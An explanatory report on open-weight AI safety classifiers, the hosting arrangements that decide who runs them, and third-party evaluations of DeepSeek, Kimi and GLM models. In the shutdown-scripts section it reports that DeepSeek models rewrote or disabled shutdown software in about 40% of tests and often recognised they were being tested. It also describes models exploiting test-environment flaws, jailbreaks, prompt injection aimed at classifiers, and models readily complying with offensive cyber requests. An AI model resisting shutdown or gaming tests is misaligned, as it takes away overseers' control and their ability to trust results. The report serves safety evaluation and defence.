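OpenAI released two open-weight safety classifiers in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which are fine-tuned versions of its gpt-oss models. The operator supplies a written policy and the text to judge. The model reasons through the policy, then returns a verdict and its reasoning, which a person can inspect. Both models handle only text and use the Apache 2.0 licence. The smaller one fits on a graphics chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed.

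OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one on an internal test. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies because the test applied several policies to each text and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. With five policies and independent errors, for example, a classifier that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right only 47% of the time. The much larger GPT-5 scored 43.2% with reasoning, and OpenAI's private classifier, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%.

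OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for developers who have few examples and can tolerate delay. The reasoning is slow and takes a lot of computation, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computation in some OpenAI launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

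Another weakness is that the classifier has to read text an attacker may have written, which can contain instructions aimed at the classifier. When OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, the smaller one resisted attempts to override its instructions 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the gpt-oss model it came from. OpenAI didn't run this test on the models as classifiers, so the risk in that use remains unmeasured.

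Mistral's Shieldstral, released in August 2026, is smaller and skips the reasoning. It has 3.8 billion parameters, accepts images as well as text, and uses the Apache 2.0 licence. The operator supplies general instructions, one yes-or-no question such as whether the text promotes violence, and the content. The model calculates how strongly it favours "yes" (*z*₁) and "no" (*z*₂) as the next word, and the software converts these into a score between 0 and 1:

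*s* = e^*z*₁ / (e^*z*₁ + e^*z*₂).

By default, a score above 0.5 counts as a violation. Since the model produces only one token, it is much faster than a reasoning classifier. But each policy needs a separate run, unless the operator lists several together and asks whether the content is unsafe overall.

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained on 54.1 million examples. Some of these teach it to answer the specific question asked instead of reacting to anything unpleasant. The researchers had a language model rewrite harmless text to break one rule but not a similar one, then paired the result with questions about both rules. For instance, a description of a kidnapping should get "yes" for kidnapping and "no" for physical violence. In a validation test on unfamiliar categories, a version trained without these examples detected only 46% of violations,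 with 90.8% precision. Adding the examples raised detection to 95% and lowered precision to 76%.

The finished model scored 91.3 on a separate test of unfamiliar policies, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 94.1. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* warns that encoded text, very long documents and less common languages make it less reliable. It also gives F1 scores for all the main designs side by side:

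| | Qwen3Guard 8B | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator supplies | Text | Policy and text | Instructions, a question, text or image |
| Model returns | Label and category | Reasoning and verdict | Score from 0 to 1 |
| Requests to a public chatbot (ToxicChat) | 75.6 | 79.8 | 84.1 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 74.7 | 84.0 | 81.4 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 99.3 | 94.5 | 99.4 |
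| Answers (WildGuardTest) | 79.6 | 80.7 | 80.4 |
| Toxic requests in many languages (RTP-LX) | 67.3 | 83.9 | 70.3 |

No model scores best on every test, and small differences in score mean little. Mistral averaged Qwen3Guard's scores in strict and loose modes, which hides a wide gap between them. On ToxicChat, Alibaba reported 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, so an operator who chose the right mode would get nearly the same result as with Shieldstral. The test labels are also debatable. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on another guard model, reviews that model's false positives and concludes that many of the flagged items deserved a flag, although the developers were judging their own model's errors.

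### One security question, two designs

Suppose a user pastes the public notice of a flaw in a mail server and asks for a short script that checks whether their own server has it. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle security requests, distinguishes analysis of a flaw, a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and an exploit. This request is closest to a proof of concept. The outputs below are illustrative.

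Qwen3Guard has no category for cybersecurity and puts hacking under non-violent illegal acts. If it labels a request about hacking "controversial", as it might, the service blocks the request in strict mode and answers it in loose mode. The operator could write an exception for the category to allow security work, but the category also includes theft and illegal drug production, so the exception would let through borderline questions about drugs.

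The operator of a policy-reading model has to decide what the rule should be. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) lists five considerations: how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how technically difficult the work is, how useful it is for defence, and how often legitimate users ask for it. A security company might allow analysis and scripts that only detect a flaw, but forbid code that takes control of a system.

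The documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes software in which this policy becomes the model's standing instruction and the reply ends in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The model might reason that the script only checks for the flaw, and return "SAFE". With Shieldstral, the operator would ask whether the text requests code that takes control of a system, and might get a score of 0.2, below the threshold. If a bank used either model for its customer-service chatbot with a policy against all security testing, the same request would count as a violation.

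Neither design can determine who owns the server. The framework's emphasis on content helps here, because a false story about the user's purpose doesn't change what the script does. But the operator now has to write a good policy, and gpt-oss-safeguard comes with no default. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a competing guard model, had to supply its own policy to test gpt-oss-safeguard, so its results partly measure that policy's wording.

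### Which releases include a classifier

No flagship open-weight model is known to include a safety classifier in its download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that open-weight models in general largely lack safeguards that operate during use. That is weaker evidence than a check of every release's files, which might turn up an exception.

Alibaba, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Google and Nvidia publish guard models as separate downloads. Someone who downloads Qwen or gpt-oss therefore gets the matching classifier only if they also download, install and connect it. Mistral doesn't host Shieldstral, so customers have to run it themselves, according to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*.

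Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai seem to offer less. Mistral compared Shieldstral with ten other guard models, and none came from these three companies. Users of these companies' models can still add someone else's classifier, since a guard model that reads ordinary text can check text from any model.

### Routers, answer checkers and security models

A router chooses which model handles a request. It can use a classifier's label, as Anthropic's fallback does, or save money by sending easy questions to a cheaper model.

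Other components check for specific problems. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which has only 86 million parameters, screens for jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in text. IBM's Granite Guardian models can also check for invented claims when a model uses tools or retrieved documents, which helps with reliability but does not rule out answers that are accurate and dangerous.

A guard model can also help train the main model. Zhao and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model whenever Qwen3Guard judged its output safe, and its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When they also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the rate fell to 5.3%, while another guard model still judged 98.1% of the model's answers safe. This is a form of refusal training, so the trained behaviour comes with every download but can be undone.

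Cisco's open-weight Antares security models search code for vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. They help defenders repair software but don't screen requests as safety classifiers do. Specialised training can also weaken a model's own refusals. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes three security models whose developers focused on cyber ability and left out a separate stage of safety training. In tests with repeated attempts over several turns, these models complied with harmful cyber requests 87% to 96% of the time, more often than the models they were built from.

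### Expert biology and cyber misuse

The released guard models mainly cover ordinary moderation. Qwen3Guard has no category for biology or chemistry, and it lists weapons under violence. In Shieldstral's test of unfamiliar policies, one of the 52 detailed categories covers weapons of mass destruction and four cover cybercrime. OpenAI added no biology or cybersecurity data when it trained gpt-oss-safeguard. An operator can write a biology policy for Shieldstral or gpt-oss-safeguard, but the model still needs enough expertise to recognise what the policy describes.

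National priorities also shape the lists. The 8B Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 on Alibaba's own Chinese test of politically sensitive requests, while no rival scored above 48.3. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse.

The most direct test is in biology. For *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), Quan, Hao and colleagues wrote 631 requests to design toxic proteins and 300 harmless protein requests. They compared two general guard models with BioSafe-Guard, a small classifier they built from a language model trained on biomedical papers.

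| Classifier | Toxin requests blocked | Harmless protein requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | About 84% | 11.3% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | About 25% | 9.3% |
| BioSafe-Guard | 98.9% | 1.0% |

Llama Guard 3 did better than might be expected from its general categories, but it blocked one harmless request in nine, which would make it hard for a protein laboratory to use. The specialised classifier needed only 600 training examples, though part of its advantage arose because those examples came from the same protein database as the test. Its detection rate fell to 92% when the researchers disguised harmful requests as legitimate research. They did not test Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral.

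A narrow test can miss a classifier's false alarms. The researchers trained a second classifier on the same 600 examples, starting from a general language model instead of a biomedical one. It blocked 97.5% of the toxin requests and only 0.7% of the harmless protein requests. But when they placed it in front of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the model's score on ordinary biology exam questions fell from 94% to 55.5%. With BioSafe-Guard, the score was 93.2%.

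Answers are harder still to check when they are protein sequences, which are strings of letters with no warning words. They give a classifier trained on conversations little evidence to use. Quan and colleagues asked five general language models to judge such answers, and the best caught only 17.5% of the sequences that specialised software had marked as plausible toxins. The software's labels were predictions, and nobody made the proteins to confirm them.

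Chemistry classifiers have a similar problem, since the name of a dangerous compound appears in safety advice as well as in requests to make it. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) describes a guard that assesses the compound and the requested action separately, then combines the results. In its developers' test, the guard blocked or held for review every request to do something with a high-risk compound, and allowed most requests for descriptions or protective advice.

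There is less published evidence of this kind for cybersecurity. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guard models in eight areas, including cybersecurity, and found that they tended to be strong in some areas and weak in others. A high average score on general moderation tests is therefore weak evidence that a guard model will handle exploit requests well, and an operator who needs that protection would have to test the model on security questions first.

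## Who runs the classifier when the weights are public

Developers publish guard models separately from their main models, so somebody has to install one, connect it to the main model and decide what happens when it flags a request. Who does this depends on whether people use the main model through its developer's hosted service, through another company that hosts the weights, or by hosting it themselves.

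Moonshot's Kimi K3 is available by all three routes, though few people can host it themselves. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) puts the download at 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot keeps it that small by storing most of the weights in about half a byte each. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on 64 or more AI chips. But one user's account, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each, where the weights filled about 103 of each chip's 141 gigabytes.

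Anyone without servers like these needs a host. When Moonshot released the weights on 27 July 2026, OpenRouter already offered K3 from seven providers. According to Willison, most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

| | Moonshot's service | Another company's hosting | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can add or omit a classifier | Moonshot; a business customer can add a second one | The host and its business customer | The operator |
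| Who sets the rules and threshold | Moonshot | The host, the customer or both | The operator |
| Who can log conversations | Moonshot and its business customer | The host and its business customer | The operator |
| Who can cut off a user | Moonshot | The host can cut off the customer, who can cut off its own users | The operator |
| Who pays for screening | Moonshot, out of its prices | The host for its defaults, the customer for additions | The operator |

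### Moonshot's own service

Moonshot screens both requests and answers on its API. If the filter flags either one, the customer receives an error message that the request was "considered high risk". According to Moonshot AI's *Troubleshooting*, the company cannot disclose which safety rule caused the error, but customers can try narrowing the request or removing anything that might have caused a false positive. Customers therefore have to guess what triggered the filter, whereas Anthropic tells its business customers which category of classifier stopped a request.

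The consumer app has its own terms, Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), which took effect on 4 August 2026. They let the company block or delete content, suspend paid features and close accounts without notice. They also forbid users from evading the filter with garbled text, words that sound alike, or jailbreaks. Moonshot can enforce these terms because it runs the servers and knows which account sent each request.

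### What Chinese law requires

Moonshot also has legal reasons to filter. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, make companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China responsible for the content their services generate. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model, and report it to the authorities. The provider must also act against users who break the law with the service, for example by warning them or suspending their access, and must keep records. A company could hardly meet these duties at scale without automatic filtering.

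Moonshot AI cites the Cybersecurity Law as a reason for keeping activity logs even after a user closes an account. The *Measures for the Identification of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Synthetic Content* require labels on AI-generated material. Moonshot adds a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and forbids users from removing either.

The app's terms indicate which harms the filtering targets. They prohibit content that opposes the basic principles of the constitution, subverts state power, undermines national unity or insults heroes and martyrs. They also prohibit terrorism, ethnic hatred, cults, rumours, pornography, gambling and violence, and a further list covers material such as gossip and vulgarity. The terms forbid hacking and supplying hacking tools as well. The lists don't include biological or chemical weapons, which would have to come under broader bans,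 such as those on terrorism and on uses that seriously harm human health.

Moonshot's filter may cover more than the terms suggest. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) found that it blocked many biology test questions, while the same weights hosted by Together AI had no such filter. Moonshot also filters requests from customers outside China. Moonshot AI's *Error codes* lists the "high risk" error for the international API, and the company's Chinese documentation lists the same error for the domestic API.

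None of this filtering comes with the download, because the software runs on Moonshot's servers. The legal duty falls on whoever offers the service. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes China's rules as unusually well developed for AI services hosted in the country, especially on political censorship and monitoring. An American company that hosts K3 for American customers doesn't have those duties. Even in China, the Interim Measures don't cover an institute that runs K3 only for its own researchers. A Chinese company that downloads K3 and opens a public chatbot has to supply its own filter and labels.

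Some political restrictions come with the weights. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built in at release. A copy downloaded abroad may therefore avoid certain political subjects even without an external filter.

### What the K3 licence requires

Moonshot AI could have used the licence it publishes with K3's weights to require safeguards from other hosts. The licence has special conditions for "Model as a Service" businesses, which let others run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a business and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before making any commercial use of K3.

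The threshold applies to the whole group's revenue, so a large cloud company needs an agreement even before it earns anything from K3. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The rule doesn't apply to products that use K3 only within specific features, or to services that just relay requests to another host.

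A second condition requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. The licence for the earlier Kimi K2 had a similar condition but did not require large hosts to sign an agreement. Neither K3 condition applies to internal use or to use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.

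The license doesn't require licensees to run a classifier, log conversations or check customers' identities. It does require them to obey applicable laws, so any duty to screen has to come from the law where they operate. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, covers the model's design, test scores and use, but has no section on safeguards and doesn't require any. The launch announcement warns that K3 can make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and recommends written instructions to limit this. These instructions can make the model more predictable for a user who wants that, but they don't screen for misuse.

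A large host can't lawfully sell access to K3 without a separate agreement with Moonshot, so Moonshot could also refuse to sign unless the host ran a classifier. It has no comparable power over a company that uses K3 internally. Hosts can pass conditions on to their own customers, and some already do for commercial reasons. Databricks, for example, forbids customers from using Kimi models or their outputs to build competing AI systems, and from removing Moonshot's notices.

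### What other hosts apply by default

The same model on the same company's servers can come with or without a filter, depending on where the customer buys it. Fireworks AI hosts open-weight models and sells access directly. Its *Model guardrails* states that the company applies no guardrails to language models by default, and suggests that customers add a guard model such as Llama Guard or use an outside service.

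Customers can also get K3 on Fireworks' servers through Microsoft's Foundry platform. Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* describes the arrangement as a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that data will leave Microsoft's systems. According to Microsoft's instructions for models hosted this way, which predate K3, Microsoft applies its default guardrail unless the customer chooses another. A customer who keeps the default settings should therefore get a filter through Foundry but not directly from Fireworks.

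Microsoft's filter is an ordinary moderation system. According to Microsoft's documentation for the older version of Foundry, it blocks hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm at medium severity or above in both requests and answers. It also looks for jailbreak attempts in requests and for protected text and code in answers. It has no category for biology or hacking, so the default settings offer little protection against an expert-level request on either subject unless the request also looks violent or resembles a jailbreak. Customers can reconfigure the filter for each model they deploy. Microsoft does not evaluate the safety of Fireworks-hosted models and makes customers solely responsible for doing so.

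Amazon's monitoring of its Bedrock service varies by model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, apart from a temporary exemption for some customers. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. It exempts OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard. It lists no Chinese model among those whose traffic it keeps. Amazon already monitors OpenAI's closed models, so it could evidently monitor gpt-oss in the same way. The exemption suggests that monitoring depends more on what developers ask for than on what the host can do.

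Some of Amazon's checks on Bedrock apply across models. Amazon scans for images of child sexual abuse, and may block the request and report it. It leaves it to customers to add further screening of requests.

Databricks hosts K3 in the United States and offers guardrails, conversation logs and access controls through its gateway, the software that customers' requests pass through. In its announcement, Databricks promotes "safety guardrails on every request and response" but tells customers to configure the gateway and doesn't state which guardrails are on by default. Nvidia offers a trial service for K3, and NVIDIA (2026) makes users responsible for adding guardrails before they deploy the model.

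Hosts also know little about who is using the model. Suppose a travel company builds a chatbot on hosted K3 and one of its customers asks for help with an attack. The host sees a request from the travel company's account. It can ask the company to explain, and suspend the account if the company breaks the rules or doesn't reply, as AWS reserves the right to do. The travel company knows which customer sent the request, so it is usually up to the company to cut off that customer without affecting everyone else.

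A host can also suspend a user only from its own service. Someone who loses access to one K3 host can open an account with another, often at the same price, and the second host won't have the first one's logs unless the two share them. An attacker could also split a task across several hosts at once. It would be much harder to assemble a record for K3 like the one Anthropic keeps for 30 days to detect such attacks.

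### Self-hosting

According to Semafor, the technology scholar Samm Sacks said that the safety of Chinese models depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. Sacks was discussing worries about data going to China, but the point also holds for classifiers. A hospital that hosts K3 on its own servers can keep patients' data away from Moonshot, choose a classifier that tolerates medical questions, and decide how long to store the logs. It can also turn the classifier off, possibly without anyone outside knowing.

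Operators can run an open-weight model on rented clusters. *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, for example, describes two ways to do this. The cloud company can stop renting machines to a customer it suspects of misuse, but the customer installs the model, handles the requests and decides whether to screen them.

The cost of hardware is a real obstacle for individuals who want to run K3 without supervision. Webster estimates that running the most capable open-weight models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. That won't stop a government or a well-funded criminal group, and smaller open-weight models need far less hardware.

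### What a classifier costs

An operator who decides to run a classifier has to pay for the computation. The amount a language model needs for each token is roughly proportional to its active parameters, the ones it uses for that token. If a classifier reads every token that the main model processes, then

added computation ≈ classifier's active parameters / main model's active parameters.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Most of its parameters are in 896 groups, called experts, and each token uses 16 of these plus the parts of the model that are always active. Running a guard model beside K3 therefore adds relatively little compute. The first three rows below apply the formula to guard models that use all their parameters. The last two are for a cascade, in which a first check uses *c*₁ of compute and passes a share *p* of traffic to a second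 check that uses *c*₂, so the total is *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂. All the figures are illustrative.

| Set-up | Calculation | Added computation |
|---|---|---|
| 4-billion guard, main model with 40 billion active | 4 / 40 | 10% |
| 4-billion guard, Kimi K3 | 4 / 104 | 3.8% |
| 8-billion guard, Kimi K3 | 8 / 104 | 7.7% |
| Cascade that passes on 5% of traffic | 1% + 5% × 50% | 3.5% |
| Same cascade, passing on 40% | 1% + 40% × 50% | 21% |

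On a service for virologists or security researchers, the first check might flag far more of the traffic as suspicious, and most of the cascade's saving would disappear.

Anyone who runs the model can read its activations, so Fireworks or a self-hosting bank could train a linear probe for K3 and use it as a first check that takes little compute. A business that uses K3 through an API generally receives only text, so it would need a separate guard model.

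In long conversations, a guard model can add much more computation than the formula suggests. A host usually stores the main model's calculations for the earlier part of a conversation so that it doesn't repeat them at every turn. Moonshot AI reports that this works for more than 90% of input in coding tasks, and it charges a tenth of the normal price for that input. Suppose a conversation has reached 100,000 tokens and the host has stored K3's calculations for 90,000 of them. K3 processes only the 10,000 new tokens, but a 4-billion-parameter guard that rereads everything processes all 100,000. The guard then adds about 38% to the computation for that input instead of 3.8%. The operator can avoid most of this increase by storing the guard's calculations too.

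If prices were proportional to computation, the 3.8% would come to about 58 cents on Moonshot's $15 price for a million tokens of output. That is a small sum for a bank worried about misuse. But several hosts sell the same model at the same price, so a host that pays for screening itself earns less on each sale than one that leaves screening to its customers.

Self-hosters also need a little memory for the guard. At two bytes per parameter, a 4-billion-parameter guard takes up 8 gigabytes. In the 16-chip set-up, K3's weights left about 38 gigabytes free on each chip, so the guard could fit on one of them, but that chip would have less room for the stored calculations.

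For many services, delay will matter more than computation. An input classifier can read the request while the main model begins its answer, so it may add almost no delay. If a classifier checks the complete answer before it is shown, the user has to wait for the whole answer and the check instead of starting to read almost immediately. At 50 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds to write, before the check. A streaming classifier that holds back the latest 40 tokens would delay the text by 0.8 seconds at the same speed.

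K3 always reasons before it answers, and its API returns both the reasoning and the answer. A classifier that checks only the answer could miss dangerous details in the reasoning, so the operator has to screen both or hide the reasoning from users.

With a cascade, most users won't notice a delay. If the second check takes two seconds and applies to 5% of requests, the average delay is 0.1 seconds, but users whose requests get the second check wait the full two seconds. Short delays matter more for AI agents, which may call a model hundreds of times to finish one task. Half a second of screening on each of 200 consecutive calls would add 100 seconds.

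## What added guardrails change in tests of open-weight models

Whether a guardrail is worth these drawbacks depends on how much harmful behaviour it prevents, and the clearest way to measure that is to test the same model with and without one. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, ran this test on DeepSeek's flagship model and published the results in November 2026.

### How Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

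Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) evaluates the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek released on 13 August. The tests cover offensive cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes resisting shutdown and acting covertly. The report compares the model with the April version, two other Chinese open-weight models (Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3), and OpenAI's closed GPT 5.6 Sol. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the report contains 36 evaluations, of which 16 measured what the model could do, 13 measured how it tended to behave, and 7 measured how well its safeguards resisted attack.

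All the testing was "black-box", meaning the researchers sent requests through an API and judged the replies without examining or changing the weights. The results without guardrails therefore come from a model whose refusal training is intact. Someone who downloads V4 Pro can also fine-tune it to refuse less, so these results aren't the worst case for an open-weight model.

The researchers also read the test logs for anything that might distort the scores. If a model refuses a hacking exercise, for example, the test may record a failure and make a capable model look weak. They also checked whether the model had seen test questions in training or found ways around the intended problem. They found few outright shortcuts, but the model tended to search for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment.

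V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests, and Concordia AI thinks it could make some dual-use work easier, such as fixing failed laboratory experiments. Its chemistry knowledge was extensive but not the best in the group. It was worse than the April version at covertly manipulating people because its attempts were easier to spot.

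DeepSeek paid for the assessment. Concordia AI says that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. A consultancy that hopes for more work still has some reason to please its client, but several of the published results are unfavorable to DeepSeek. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reports that an outside group, the American research organization FAR.AI, had earlier reached a similar conclusion, finding V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas.

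### What the guardrail was

Concordia AI's public summary mentions "additional guardrails" and a "guarded API" but doesn't list their parts. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) identifies them as DeepSeek's own, and *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes them as filters on the provider's side. The guardrails may have included classifiers for requests, answers, or both. They may also have included standing instructions to the model, which would change its behavior without screening requests or answers.

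A self-hoster can't assume from these results that Qwen3Guard or another downloadable classifier would work as well as DeepSeek's filters. The summary also doesn't give a false-positive rate, so a company can't judge how many harmless requests it would have to block to get the same protection.

### Shutdown scripts

The tests of loss of control produced the result that drew the most attention. Faisal describes a computer environment that contained a script for switching the model off once it had finished its task. Without guardrails, the model rewrote the script in 40% of the relevant tests to avoid being shut down. In one case it changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working. With guardrails, the rate fell to 12%.

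The model rewrote the script in 40% of runs without guardrails and 12% with them, a reduction of 70%. The precision of that figure depends on the number of runs, which the summary doesn't include. If each rate came from 25 runs, the model rewrote the script ten times without guardrails and three times with them, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. With 100 runs each, chance would almost never produce it.

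The 40% rate also doesn't show how often V4 Pro resists shutdown in everyday use, because the researchers wrote scenarios in which a shutdown would get in the way, and most users never put the model in that position. According to Faisal, 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs showed signs that the model had noticed it was in a test. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the script as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The difference between the two conditions is more informative than either rate, provided that the model noticed the test about equally often in both.

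Another Chinese group found similar behaviour without funding from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organisation, ran 34 evaluations on a smaller and later model, V4.1 Flash. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the researchers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun also saw signs that the model had detected it was being tested.

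The 39% and 40% figures are probably close by coincidence, since the models and tests differed. The fall to 2% is more useful because a single instruction produced it. Much of the resistance seems to come from the model putting its task first when it has no instructions about a shutdown. If DeepSeek's guardrails included such an instruction, it could explain much of the fall from 40% to 12% without any classifier. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API, where the company's ordinary filters were presumably running, but those filters evidently didn't prevent the 39% result.

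Anyone who self-hosts the model can write the same instruction for free. They can also keep the shutdown script where the model has no permission to edit it, which works regardless of how the model behaves.

### Safety scores under attack

Concordia AI next tested V4 Pro against adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker changes approach in response to the model's refusals. Its safety scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by roughly 40 to 65 points, depending on the area. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

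What a point on a safety score means depends on the test. The simplest tests count the share of harmful requests that a model declines, while others grade each answer. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous knowledge in chemistry and biology, scores a model's defence over a conversation that becomes steadily more dangerous. The score reflects whether the model detected the escalation, how much dangerous content it revealed, whether it stayed coherent, and whether its defence lasted to the end. Eight of the twelve models in the study, including every DeepSeek model, did worst on the amount of dangerous content revealed. A simple count of refusals might miss this weakness, since a model can detect a dangerous conversation and still reveal too much.

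*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which summarises Concordia AI's earlier monitoring of fifteen developers in 2025, reports that only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 on every safeguard test. If the newer scores work in a similar way, losing 40 points would take a model from roughly the level of the best closed models to one at which its safeguards fail more often than they hold.

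The summary doesn't match each loss to its gain, so subtracting one published range from the other doesn't give the net changes. But the smallest gain, 18.2 points, is well below the smallest loss, about 40. If Concordia AI measured the losses without guardrails, then in at least one area the guardrails left the model more than 20 points short of its score before the attack. For example, a model that scored 90 before the attack would end at about 68 after a loss of 40 and a gain of 18.2, or at about 43 if the loss were 65.

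Neither level of protection would stop a determined attacker for long. If a score of 70 means that 70% of attempts fail, someone who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once. A hosted service can notice the repeated attempts and close the account, so the guardrail may protect better than this in practice.

The large gain in biology has at least two possible explanations. DeepSeek's filter may be good at recognising dangerous biology, which has a more distinctive vocabulary than exploits, since these can look much like ordinary code. Or the filter may block biology questions broadly, as Moonshot's did in Agarwal's audit. Determining which is right would require the filter's false-positive rate on harmless biology questions.

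Concordia AI concludes that V4 Pro with guardrails is at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. This is reassuring for DeepSeek's API customers, but it's a fair comparison of the models only if the others were tested with similar guardrails. For someone choosing which weights to download, the relevant scores are those measured without guardrails.

### Models that rarely refuse cyber tasks

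V4 Pro's safety scores fell by 40 points, so they were at least that high to begin with. By contrast, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber and biology capabilities.

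The results differ sharply, but Opus 4.7 is a closed model, so its refusals could come from its training or from safeguards on Anthropic's service. GLM-5.2's result is easier to interpret because neither its refusal training nor any filter on the route SaferAI used stopped any task. A person with the weights wouldn't need to remove any safeguards to get help with tasks like these.

GLM models don't comply with everything, however. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades nine developers on public safety tests. It gives Z.ai a B− for offensive cybersecurity, just below the B that Anthropic and OpenAI receive, while DeepSeek gets a D−. One of the tests behind these grades, CySecBench, uses requests for offensive cyber help and rates each reply from flat refusal to a complete answer with working code. A refusal rate applies only to the kind of request in the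 test, so a model might decline many of these requests and still carry out a long technical exercise in which no single step looks criminal. The dashboard may also have used a different version of GLM.

How often V4 Pro refuses depends heavily on the kind of request. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* reports that the August version refused none of the 840 tasks on CyberGym, a test that uses flaws in real software and took about 89 turns per task. Fireworks sells access to the model and presents this result as an advantage. It is an advantage for a company repairing its own software, because a refusal halfway through a long task wastes the work already paid for, but the lack of refusals would also help an intruder.

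The models rank differently in chemistry and biology. In *FUSE*, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 73.3 for its defence, against 99.6 for the best Claude models. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 were statistically indistinguishable, at about 96. A filter may have raised K3's score, because *FUSE* tested models through APIs and Moonshot screens biology on its own service. Claude Opus 4's score also varied by subject, with 97 in biology and 82 in chemistry.

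### The UK and US assessment of Kimi K3

K3's good score in *FUSE* did not carry over to cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the model in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot released the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or conduct offensive operations.

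The first test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each task gives the model a known flaw, and the model tries to complete the stages of a working exploit. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

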